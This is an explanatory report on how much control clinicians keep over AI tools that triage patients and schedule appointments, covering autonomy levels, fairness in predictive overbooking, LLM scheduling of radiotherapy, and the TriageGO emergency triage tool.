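# Doctor-in-the-loop control of AI-generated clinical schedules: who keeps the final decision in medical practice

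## What the AI proposes and what it means to have the final decision

Clinics and hospitals use software to help decide which patients a clinician should see first, in which appointment slot, and when each patient should come back. This is a form of clinical decision support, which means software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient. Older programs worked from fixed rules and menus, while newer ones can read a patient's own description of a problem, often with a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. Some of the newer programs can also fill in the booking. A person usually keeps the right to reject what the software proposes. Discussions tend to call this person "the doctor", but it is often a nurse or a scheduler acting under a doctor's authority.

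### One patient, three decisions

Joan Pruitt, an invented patient, is 67 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. On a Monday morning she types into her clinic's website that she has been getting out of breath on the stairs since Saturday. The cause could be a chest infection, heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, and a large clot can kill within hours. Nobody can tell the cause from the message alone.

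Someone has to decide how urgent Joan's case is. Sorting patients by how quickly they need care is called triage, and US emergency departments express the result as an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Under-triage would mean rating Joan as less urgent than she is, and over-triage as more urgent. In US primary care, a medical assistant or care coordinator typically reads a message like hers before routing it to a physician, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a 2026 study of message triage for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In many clinics, a registered nurse between the two grades the symptom using a written protocol that the clinic's doctors have approved, so the nurse makes the decision under the doctors' authority.

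Joan then needs a slot and a clinician. A scheduler normally finds them, following the clinic's rules about visit lengths and which staff see which complaints. This work can change a clinical decision, although it looks clerical. If the nurse has written "same day" and the scheduler finds nothing before Thursday, somebody has to fit Joan in or send her to an emergency department. A scheduler who books Thursday instead has overruled the nurse, perhaps without noticing.

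The clinician who examines Joan, usually a doctor or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe), decides how soon she should return. The scheduler turns that interval, say two weeks, into a date.

Software can now propose an answer at each of these points. In October 2024 the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, which serves 4.9 million patients, added such a tool to its patient portal (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Patients type their reason for wanting an appointment into a free-text box instead of picking from a menu. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*, those with a severe complaint, such as chest tightness, may reach a clinician immediately, while the tool points others to self-directed options.

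### Advice, a prepared action, an action already taken

Suppose the software flags Joan as needing a visit today. It might show this advice on the nurse's screen, and the nurse then calls Joan and asks the scheduler for a slot. It might instead fill in a 2:40 appointment with Dr. Brandt, draft a text to Joan, and wait for the nurse to approve both with a click. Or it might book the appointment and send the text itself, and the nurse learns of both from a log.

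The medical judgment is the same in all three versions, but they differ in what happens if the nurse does nothing. If the software only gives advice or prepares a booking for confirmation, Joan gets no appointment. If the software has already made the booking, it stands until somebody cancels it, whether or not it was a good one.

Existing AI products range from those that propose an action to those that carry it out. Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual care service in Los Angeles, takes the patient's history by chat and recommends treatments, which physicians then review and approve, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cedars-Sinai's AI tool offers 24/7 patient support, shows promising results*. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook chapter for hospital leaders, describes inbox tools that route patient messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them. Whether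 such a tool drafts or sends may depend on a setting, so readers can easily miss this important distinction in a product description. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, states that drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously "are not equivalent levels of agency".

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes a system for managing chronic disease that deliberately blurs the line between recommending an action and taking it. The system sorts its actions into three routes. It carries out low-risk operational steps, such as scheduling a follow-up visit, without a clinician. Actions above a risk threshold wait for a clinician's review. In between, the system shows the clinician a recommended decision and carries it out if the clinician doesn't respond within a set time. This middle route looks on screen like a prepared action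 awaiting approval, but it counts as an action the system takes if the test is what happens when the clinician does nothing.

### The autonomy gradient, A0 to A4

The viewpoint *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) arranges these possibilities on a five-level scale. The level names below come from that paper, with invented examples about Joan.

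| Level | Name | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software puts Joan's message, drug list and last heart scan on one screen. It offers no view on urgency. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests acuity level 2 and a visit today. The nurse decides, and the scheduler books by hand. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in the 2:40 slot and drafts the text to Joan. Neither goes out until the nurse confirms. |
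| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Within limits that the clinic's doctors set in advance, the software books the slot and texts Joan. The nurse can see the booking afterwards and cancel it. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | After the visit the software runs Joan's follow-up for months. It reads the weight and oxygen levels she measures at home, moves her appointments forward or back, and adapts the plan as her readings change. |

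A level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, not to a whole product. The same software could be at A1 when it grades Joan's urgency, at A2 when it proposes her slot, and at A3 when it sends her a reminder the night before. The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorizes that specific case. Liu and Liu also describe each arrangement by how strongly the output influences the decision, how far into the future its effects reach, and how far its scope can adapt.

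Utah's trial of Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals shows why we have to look at the workflow to determine who has the final decision. According to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in November 2026. That
 puts the trial at A2 on the gradient, although it has drawn attention as a test of autonomous medicine.

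Liu and Liu name two of the steps between levels. They call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, where the software's output changes from words for a person to act on to something a computer can execute. Above this boundary, they require explicit, informed authorization of the specific case before anything leaves the system. A nurse who ticks "select all" and approves thirty bookings at once would hardly meet that condition, even though each booking carries the nurse's name.

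Moving from A1 to A2 also makes rejecting the advice more work than following it. At A1 the nurse has to act to follow the advice and can ignore it by doing nothing. At A2 the nurse can agree with one click, but disagreeing means opening the chart, finding another slot and perhaps typing a reason. This extra work is a concern because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available information shows it is wrong.

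The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where approval of each case ends. The doctors who wrote the limits for Joan's clinic authorized a class of bookings months earlier, without knowing that Joan existed. An action that the system carries out under this kind of advance authorization is a delegated action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, published in June 2026, also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition, at Level 3 of its own scale. Both scales are still proposals, and Liu and Liu ask for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They also don't assume that every task should move up the scale, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task indefinitely.

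The more common "loop" terms map onto the gradient. A human in the loop must approve each case before anything happens, which describes A2, and also A1, where a person does the acting. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and the human can step in, which describes A3 and A4 as long as somebody is watching. In *AI and Human Oversight*, which uses automated patient scheduling as one of its worked examples, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define "human in the loop" more loosely, as active involvement with real-time feedback. They recommend it for medium and high risks, and a human on the loop for low ones. They also add "human in command", for people who hold ultimate authority over a system even while it runs autonomously.

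Not everyone thinks it is safer for clinicians to approve each case. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Harvard-affiliated education and research center, argued at a 2025 symposium that clinicians should move from in the loop to on the loop, because reviewing everything scales badly and may erode their skills. He also said that hospitals must start with a human in the loop and work toward having one on the loop, according to a report on the speech by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

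### The right to overrule and the ability to do it

At A2 the nurse at Joan's clinic has formal authority over the booking, which cannot go ahead without the nurse's consent. This does not guarantee effective control. Suppose the nurse has eighty prepared bookings to clear in an hour, which allows 45 seconds for each. The software has graded Joan at level 4 and offered her a visit on Friday. Three weeks ago Joan had a knee replaced at another hospital, which makes a clot in the lung much more likely, but the discharge letter is a scanned file that the software did not read and the approval screen does not show. The nurse approves the booking without this information, and the case will be recorded as reviewed by a registered nurse.

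*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 published reports, distinguishes between signing off on a decision and controlling it. A signature documents that a checkpoint existed. Whether the person there had control depends on their information, time, competence and independence, on how much of the system they can see, and on whether they can in practice interrupt or correct it. The review also separates three things covered by the phrase "final decision". Task execution is what the system does, such as filling the Friday slot. Decision authority is the power to approve or stop it. Accountability is the duty to explain the booking to Joan's family if she collapses on Wednesday.

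Four of the 28 reports covered patient-facing workflows that researchers had evaluated live or prospectively, and in all four a nurse or physician kept final authority over any consequential clinical decision. In one outpatient reception system, the nurse stepped in when the software's uncertainty triggered a review. In a system that phoned patients before procedures, a nurse had to attest to every call. In other reports, nurses only scored outputs afterwards, which tests a system but gives nobody control over a patient's care. El Arab and colleagues found no study that had compared ways of assigning accountability or examined what happens after an AI-related error. They raise the possibility that nurses will have to answer for outputs they could not really control, but make clear that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

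A draft Utah law of November 2026 makes the same distinction by requiring "meaningful review" of some clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would not qualify if the clinician had too many outputs to review, too little time or too little information. Nor would any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, which would rule out the act-on-silence route described earlier.

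Clinicians can also lose control gradually, and scheduling is especially exposed to this because its errors are often delays. A second paper by Liu and Liu (2026), *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. The patient is traveling when a test falls due. Under a protocol that clinicians approved, the software postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step is defensible. But closing the task may have removed the only reminder, and perhaps no one is now responsible for the postponed test. A clinician could have reversed any of these steps but had no prompt to do so.

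Liu and Liu call what remains in such a case the recovery margin. It has a biological part (can treatment still work?), an operational part (can staff reach the patient and review the result in time?) and an epistemic part (does anyone still have enough reliable information to notice the problem?). Once the margin is gone, the right to overrule the software does very little. They propose automatically cutting back the software's permissions while a person still has time to act, but this has not yet been tested in practice.

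### Measuring how often the AI is right

A nurse who has time to review Joan's case still needs to know how much to trust a flag, and a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are truly urgent, and the software flags some messages as urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
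| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The other ten patients are under-triaged. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity look respectable. Overall, the software is right about 895 of 1,000 messages. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 but would miss every urgent patient.

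Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common true cases are. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in an emergency department where 300 of 1,000 patients are urgent, it flags 240 of them and 70 non-urgent patients, so 77% of its flags are correct. A nurse who learned to distrust the flags at the clinic would be wrong to keep doing so in the emergency department, and a hospital cannot infer its own positive predictive value from a figure that a vendor measured elsewhere.

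All of these numbers also depend on a reference standard, a judgment about which patients were "truly" urgent, which usually comes from people. When Kaiser Permanente in Northern California built a system to sort patient messages, triage nurses and physicians helped label about 20,000 of them for training, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research. When researchers score software against labels similar to those it learned from, they can show that it agrees with clinicians. El Arab and colleagues make this point about an emergency triage system that its developers tested on 216 standardized cases with simulated patients. In its better phase, the system matched the reference acuity level in 87% of cases and came within one level in 97%. An error of one level can still matter, because the difference between levels 2 and 3 can separate a patient who should not wait from one who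 can.

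## Appointment scheduling: how a schedule is computed and where medical judgment enters

Once a nurse has decided that Joan Pruitt needs a visit, scheduling software can propose a time. The software often arranges all of a session's patients together, so Joan's slot depends on who else needs one and how likely each patient is to turn up.

Much of the calculation in scheduling is needed because patients miss appointments. In a 2016 study of 44 specialty and primary care clinics, patients missed 23% of their appointments, with rates at individual clinics ranging from 0% to 58%, according to *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines*. An empty slot wastes the clinician's time and hurts any patient the clinic turned away that day because the schedule looked full. Some clinics therefore overbook, giving one slot to two patients in the expectation that one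 will miss it. If both arrive, the clinic runs late and everyone's stress increases, as *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) explains.

### How predictive overbooking works

Simple overbooking treats every patient as equally likely to come. Predictive overbooking starts with a machine learning model, trained on past appointments, that estimates each patient's own chance of not showing up. The model might use the day of the week and the patient's earlier no-shows, and sometimes also zip code, marital status and employment. A second program, the optimizer, then looks for the schedule with the lowest expected cost:

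> schedule cost = (w₁ × patient waiting) + (w₂ × staff overtime) + (w₃ × staff idle time)

The three quantities are averages in minutes that account for each patient's chance of turning up. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much a minute of each counts. If w₁ is 1 and w₃ is 5, the optimizer will add up to five minutes of patients' waiting to save the doctor one idle minute. No medical fact determines the right ratio, so somebody has to choose it. Representative models still minimize these three quantities, according to *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

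Suppose two patients are booked into the same 30-minute slot, each with a 40% risk of not showing up, and a coin toss decides who goes first if both come. A patient who shows up has a 60% chance of finding the other there, and then a 50% chance of going second and waiting 30 minutes. The average wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes. A patient booked alone does not wait unless an earlier appointment has overrun.

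Suppose the clinic has three slots for four patients, two with a 40% no-show risk and two with a 10% risk, and two patients must share the last slot of the day. If the two high-risk patients share it, both will turn up 36% of the time. Total expected waiting and expected overtime are then each 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 minutes, and expected idle time over the three slots is also 10.8 minutes. If the two reliable patients share the last slot instead, both turn up 81% of the time, and all three figures rise to 24.3 minutes. The first schedule has the lower weighted total whatever the weights are, so the optimizer double-books the patients who are most likely to be absent.

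*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly larger case, with five patients in four half-hour slots. The two patients judged most likely to miss their appointments share a slot, and a third high-risk patient gets the next one, which is the first to be delayed if the shared slot overruns. Of the two low-risk patients, one never waits, and the other waits only if all three high-risk patients turn up.

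### Who does the waiting

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this method at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than other patients. Under state-of-the-art predictive overbooking, the Black patients in their data waited about 30% longer than the others. This gap can arise even when the model's predictions are accurate. If the model correctly rates Black patients as less likely to come, for reasons that include poverty and lack of transport, the optimizer disproportionately puts them into or just after the shared slots, where those who do turn up wait longer.

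The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data, though the publisher's press release, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (INFORMS, 2021), presents it as a finding about doctors' offices in general. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani adds that a bad waiting-room experience may lead patients to miss more visits, which would raise their predicted no-show risk and put them in shared slots more often.

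The researchers fixed the gap by changing the objective, not the prediction. Their new objective includes only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of everyone's. Shanklin and colleagues compare this with three other remedies.

| What the clinic changes | Gap in waiting time | Loss in schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard predictive overbooking) | about 30% | none |
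| Drops individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Removes socio-economic data from the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimizes the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimizes the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

Removing zip code and employment leaves a gap because a patient's past no-shows also correlate with race. From the same experiments, Samorani and colleagues conclude that the objective that ignores race fails to deliver both efficiency and fairness, while Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it "largely avoids" the trade-off. An 8% gap is much better than 30%, but the experiments cannot settle the ethical question of how much of a gap a clinic should tolerate.

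Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, responded in the press release to the worry that the fix would leave reliable patients worse off by calling the new objective "a rare win-win-win situation". This seems slightly too strong. If Black patients wait less and the total cost still rises by 1%, then other patients must be waiting longer or the staff must be losing time, though the amounts may be small and the change may well be fair.

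A person who approves appointments one at a time will not notice any of this. Suppose the software proposes a shared slot on Tuesday at 10:00 for a patient who has missed three of the last five visits. The proposal looks sensible, and if the scheduler refuses it, the optimizer will probably offer the slot to the next most likely absentee. The disparity appears only when someone compares the groups' waiting times across hundreds of patients. At level A2 of the autonomy gradient, then, a clinic can have a person confirm every booking even though nobody at the clinic has decided which patients should wait longer. Whoever wrote the optimizer's objective made that decision, perhaps without realizing it.

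Purely human scheduling would not remove the problem. In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* (Wisniewski and Walker, 2020), seven simulated patients phoned 804 physicians' offices, which offered Black and Hispanic callers later appointments than white callers with the same insurance status. *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients' Follow-up* describes patients whom an emergency department had referred to orthopedic surgery. Black patients were less likely than any other group to get an appointment, even among people with private or military insurance, although the sample included only 48 Black patients. An objective function is easier to correct than a habit spread over many receptionists' phone calls, because it sits in one place where a clinic can test and change it.

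### Using the prediction to help patients attend

MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many disadvantaged patients, used no-show predictions to decide whom to phone. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of this approach. The trial included adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of them, in addition to the usual automated reminders. If a patient mentioned an obstacle, the scheduler offered help such as transport or a telehealth visit.

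Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports that Black patients who received a call had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who did not. The clinic kept the system after the trial. If it had used the same kind of score for predictive overbooking, these patients would have been more likely to have to wait.

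If a model wrongly flags a reliable patient, MetroHealth makes an unnecessary phone call, whereas an overbooking system gives that patient a shared slot. These predictions can be poor. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested the first version of a no-show model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. More than 142 health care organizations use the model. Among 92,457 patients at community clinics in north Texas, its AUC was 0.58. Given one random patient who missed an appointment and one who did not, the model would assign the higher risk to the one who missed it 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

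The model also overestimated risk for the high-risk group and underestimated it for the low-risk group. For Black patients, it underestimated no-shows on average. In an overbooking system, that error would spare some of them a shared slot, but in an outreach program it could mean they miss a helpful call. Agovi and colleagues still found the model modestly useful for choosing whom to contact, as long as a clinic set the cut-off for a call between 20% and 30% predicted risk.

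Inexpensive outreach can reduce missed visits. In a randomized trial of 54,066 patients, *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* found that high-risk patients missed 20.5% of visits after two automated reminders, compared with 24% to 25% after one. Because these patients still missed about one in five visits after two reminders, clinics will still have to decide whether to overbook.

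### Asking a language model for the schedule

An optimizer needs its goals as numbers, whereas an LLM can take them in ordinary language. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, May 2026) is a feasibility study that tested an LLM on one of the harder scheduling problems in medicine. Radiotherapy patients come for a course of sessions, often daily for weeks, on one of a few large machines. The study modeled a year at a department with three machines and 1,400 new patients, and ChatGPT 5.4 produced the schedules without running code or using an optimizer.

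Some rules were absolute. Patients treated twice a day needed at least six hours between sessions, and children or others needing anesthesia had to come in the morning. New courses started only at certain times and never on a Friday, so that a weekend would not interrupt them. Certain treatments could use only certain machines. Other goals were preferences, such as treating each patient at about the same time every day.

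In the first attempts, ChatGPT left some patients without appointments although there was room for them, because it had treated the task as producing a valid schedule rather than a complete one. It also put the second session of the day so late that the session sometimes ran past closing time. It applied rules inconsistently if the prompt stated them only once, so the researchers repeated the important ones. They developed the prompt on a separate set of about 40 simulated days before the final test.

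With the finished prompt, the schedules met every absolute rule, and about 99% of sessions fell within the preferred one-hour window. Adding an instruction to keep patients on the same machine cut the rate of machine switches from 52.4% to 9.4% but slightly increased idle time. When the researchers deliberately made impossible requests, such as a new course on a Friday, ChatGPT identified the conflict and did not break the rule without saying so.

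Zhang and colleagues also ran two conventional optimization programs on the same patients, using a weighted sum of eight penalties. The results depended heavily on the weights. One program kept 90% of sessions within the one-hour window under one set of weights and 45% under another that favored finishing early. The researchers did not fully tune these programs and do not claim that the LLM is better.

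They then compared all the methods with six weeks of a real clinic's schedule, covering 2,043 appointments.

| | Clinic's own schedule | LLM, three sets of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean idle gap | 466 minutes | 107 to 230 minutes |
| Sessions within the one-hour window | 86.7% | 99.5% to 99.9% |
| Days with overtime | 20% | none |
| Machine switches | 5.6% | 1.3% to 52.6% |

The comparison is biased toward the software, since the human schedulers may have worked under constraints that the researchers did not capture. The simulated year also left out emergency additions, machine breakdowns and patients who needed planning and treatment on the same day. To make room for an urgent patient, staff must work out whose appointment can move, phone that person and negotiate another time. Zhang and colleagues state that the LLM cannot replace this work.

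The proposed clinical workflow has several checks. A scheduler states the priorities in plain language, and the LLM drafts a schedule. A rule-based program then tests the draft for overlaps, missing patients, wrong machines and sessions too close together. A therapist or scheduling coordinator reviews the drafts that pass, and nothing enters the clinical system without local approval. This division of labor makes sense because a computer is much better than a tired person at checking thousands of sessions for the required six-hour gap, and it frees the reviewer to consider matters the rules don't cover.

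Plain-language goals also make the value choices easier to see. A scheduler can read and dispute "keep patients on the same machine" more easily than a weight in a formula. But that goal does not specify how many idle minutes are acceptable to avoid a machine switch, so the LLM makes that trade-off in a way nobody has written down.

### Whom to see, and how soon

Duke's Oncology Access Assistant makes recommendations that are closer to medical decisions. When a person with a new cancer diagnosis contacts the Duke Cancer Institute, a new-patient coordinator normally spends 10 to 15 minutes reading the chart and applying scheduling rules. The tool collects up to 18 months of notes, scans and test results, including notes from other health systems, and uses an LLM to apply the same rules. It recommends which clinician the patient should see ("schedule with") and how soon ("schedule within"),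 and gives its reasons with the supporting chart entries. The coordinator reviews the recommendation before finalizing the appointment, which puts the tool at A1.

The tool went live for patients with breast-related diagnoses on March 3, 2026, and coordinators used it for 77 new patients in the first three weeks, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. In a test on 30 past cases, it matched the answers of the project's clinical leads in 29, and the one mismatch came from ambiguous wording about how recent a scan was. Duke reports the result as 97% accuracy, but with only 30 cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. The test does not show whether coordinators catch the tool's errors.

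Duke's estimate of the time saved seems to leave out the time a coordinator needs to check the tool's answer. The tool takes 14 seconds on average, and Duke puts the saving over 77 patients at 15.74 hours, which is exactly the result of subtracting 14 seconds from 12.5 minutes and multiplying by 77. A coordinator who read the whole chart again would save no time. Presumably most will check only the cited entries, which is quicker but will not reveal an important note that the LLM failed to cite.

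### What expert schedulers want to keep

The best recent evidence on how experienced schedulers see their own role comes from a study of scheduling nurses' shifts rather than patients' appointments. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (October 2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a prototype with 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who regularly draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The software forecast staffing needs and suggested changes that participants could accept or decline, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift was overstaffed.

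Participants wanted a person to review any plan, mainly to check that it respected colleagues' wishes and treated them fairly. One pointed out that the system counted caregivers without distinguishing a nursing assistant from a certified nurse. Another preferred to build the basic structure personally and then adjust it with the AI, rather than receive a finished plan. Eight said they would welcome AI support if it could consider individual preferences and fairness.

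Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that final authority should remain with the planner and that the options to change or reject a suggestion should be easy to find. They also recommend including staff preferences and fairness in the optimization, instead of leaving planners to repair the schedule afterwards. The overbooking research supports this second recommendation, since a person correcting single entries can do little about a goal that was left out of the optimization.

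The participants' behavior was less reassuring than their opinions. When the software explained its suggestions, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice, and the median share spent looking at the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. Yet they accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without explanations. The researchers think the explanations partly replaced independent checking. This is plausible, but the study was small and did not score whether accepting each suggestion was the right choice.

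Showing the planners how uncertain the forecasts were did not help much either. Many looked for the peak of the shaded uncertainty band when they should have looked at its width, and their confidence in their decisions fell.

### Is scheduling merely administrative?

Kandikatla and Radeljić conclude that automated patient scheduling needs only a human on the loop. They rate the software's influence over the outcome as medium and the consequence of an error as low, because a scheduling mistake may inconvenience people but is unlikely to harm their health. In their risk matrix, these ratings amount to a low-to-medium risk. Shanklin and colleagues rely on a similar view when they suggest that US regulators are less likely to object to using race in scheduling than in diagnosis.

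For many bookings this is right. Moving an annual check from Tuesday to Wednesday makes little difference to a patient with stable blood pressure. A nine-minute wait in a shared slot is not a medical injury either, though it is unfair if the same people always have to wait.

The low rating is wrong when the schedule determines how soon a sick person gets care. If Joan has a clot in her lung, a Thursday appointment could kill her. A radiotherapy schedule that puts two sessions too close together violates a clinical requirement. Duke gives slowing disease progression as one reason for seeing new cancer patients quickly, although its account of the tool does not measure how much harm a given delay causes. Errors in cases like these have a high consequence, which combines with medium influence on Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix to give a medium-high risk that calls for a human in the loop.

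Their method also covers how likely people are to detect an error before it does harm, and scheduling does badly on this measure. An appointment three weeks too late looks like any other appointment, and nobody receives an alert when a patient gets worse at home.

It seems better to rate each scheduling decision separately than to rate scheduling as a whole. Deciding how soon a patient must be seen, and by what kind of clinician, is a medical judgment, even when a coordinator makes it by applying written rules. Once a clinician has set a latest safe date, choosing a free slot before it is mostly administrative, and monitored software could reasonably do it. The fixed-rule check that Zhang and colleagues propose could include that date as an absolute limit. If no slot is left before Joan's deadline, the software should return her case to the nurse.

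## Triage: how nurses use an AI's urgency rating

The clinic has no slot left before Joan Pruitt's deadline, so its nurse sends her to an emergency department. A triage nurse has a few minutes to give her an acuity level, which largely determines how long she waits. The usual US scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Patients at levels 1 and 2 see a clinician within minutes, and many at levels 4 and 5 go to a separate fast track. Between 50% and 70% of all patients get level 3 and face long waits, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023).

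Nurses working without AI often get the level wrong. The same article describes a study by Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, which found that nurses had mistriaged one patient in three. Of the patients who needed life-stabilizing treatment, nurses had rated only 66% at level 1 or 2. Black patients, people from poorer neighborhoods and people with complicated medical histories were especially likely to be rated wrongly.

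### From arrival data to a level

The article's authors, Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, helped develop a commercial tool to improve on these figures. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built it, and it now has the name TriageGO. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how it works. It uses what a nurse routinely records at arrival: age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, active medical problems and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and systolic blood pressure). From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

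- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in the hospital
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes after the emergency department
- admission to the hospital

The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the oxygen level is below 92%, to sort a patient into a group of past patients with similar answers. The forest combines the trees' results into one probability. Each hospital has its own version, trained on local data.

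The tool then uses thresholds to turn the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose Joan has a 12% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of surgery and a 60% chance of admission (all figures here are invented). If the level 2 threshold for critical care were 8%, the tool would recommend level 2. If it were 15%, her chance of admission would decide her level, and it is high enough to put her at level 3. A lower threshold catches more of the very sick but lengthens the queue at level 2, so whoever sets it decides who waits, much like the person who sets the weights in an overbooking program.

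The recommended level and a short explanation appear on the nurse's screen within seconds. The explanation is based on a method called Shapley values, which calculates how much each piece of data raised or lowered the patient's risk. For Joan, it might mention her low oxygen level and breathlessness, but it would leave out her recent knee replacement because the tool's inputs don't include past operations recorded in scanned letters. A nurse who asks about recent operations or notices a swollen calf has information that the tool lacks.

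The nurse can choose a different triage level from the one the AI recommends. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022), the recommendation appears and "the nurse then assigns the triage level". This is advisory support, A1 on the autonomy gradient, and a nurse makes the final rating at every visit.

The tool's developers tested it on old records before they studied it with nurses. In *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018), Levin, Toerper and colleagues applied it to 172,726 past visits and focused on the crowded level 3. The tool would have moved 14,326 of those patients to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% had needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3.

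### What changed at three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., *NEJM AI*, 2025) studied the tool in use at three emergency departments of one health system in the northeastern US. It compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits in total.

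| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses using the tool also identified more of the patients who later went to intensive care or died in the hospital, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. Nurses can always catch more of these patients by rating more people as urgent, but the share of patients rated level 1 or 2 fell. Unless the mix of patients changed, the nurses were therefore sorting better.

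The reference standard in this study is what later happened to the patient, so the result does not depend on another clinician's opinion of the right level. But if a nurse correctly rates a patient at level 2 and prompt treatment keeps that patient out of intensive care, the rating counts as a false alarm.

The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Stays shortened partly because more patients qualified for the fast track, but high-acuity patients benefited too. Their wait to move to critical care fell by more than two hours, as *What if AI ran ER triage?* also reports.

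A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. At each department, the two periods fell in opposite halves of the year, when people come in with different illnesses. The first department started using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period was a pandemic winter. Taylor and colleagues also did not establish whether patients were better off in the long run. This matters for the many extra patients at levels 4 and 5, some of whom may have been sicker than their rating suggested. Hinson (2023) reports that Johns Hopkins, which has used the tool in place of the ESI since 2017, saw a similar shift to the lower levels without any increase in risk for those patients.

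The three departments handled 9.6% more visits after the change, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. In their economic follow-up, Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A tool that made a full department 5% more efficient would pay for itself at up to $66.02 per visit under the first assumption and up to $4.69 under the second.

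The $12.6 million probably overstates the revenue that came from the tool. If stays become 5% shorter, a full department has room for roughly 5% more patients, only about half the increase these departments saw. Something else must have contributed to the rest, such as a recovery in demand after the pandemic.

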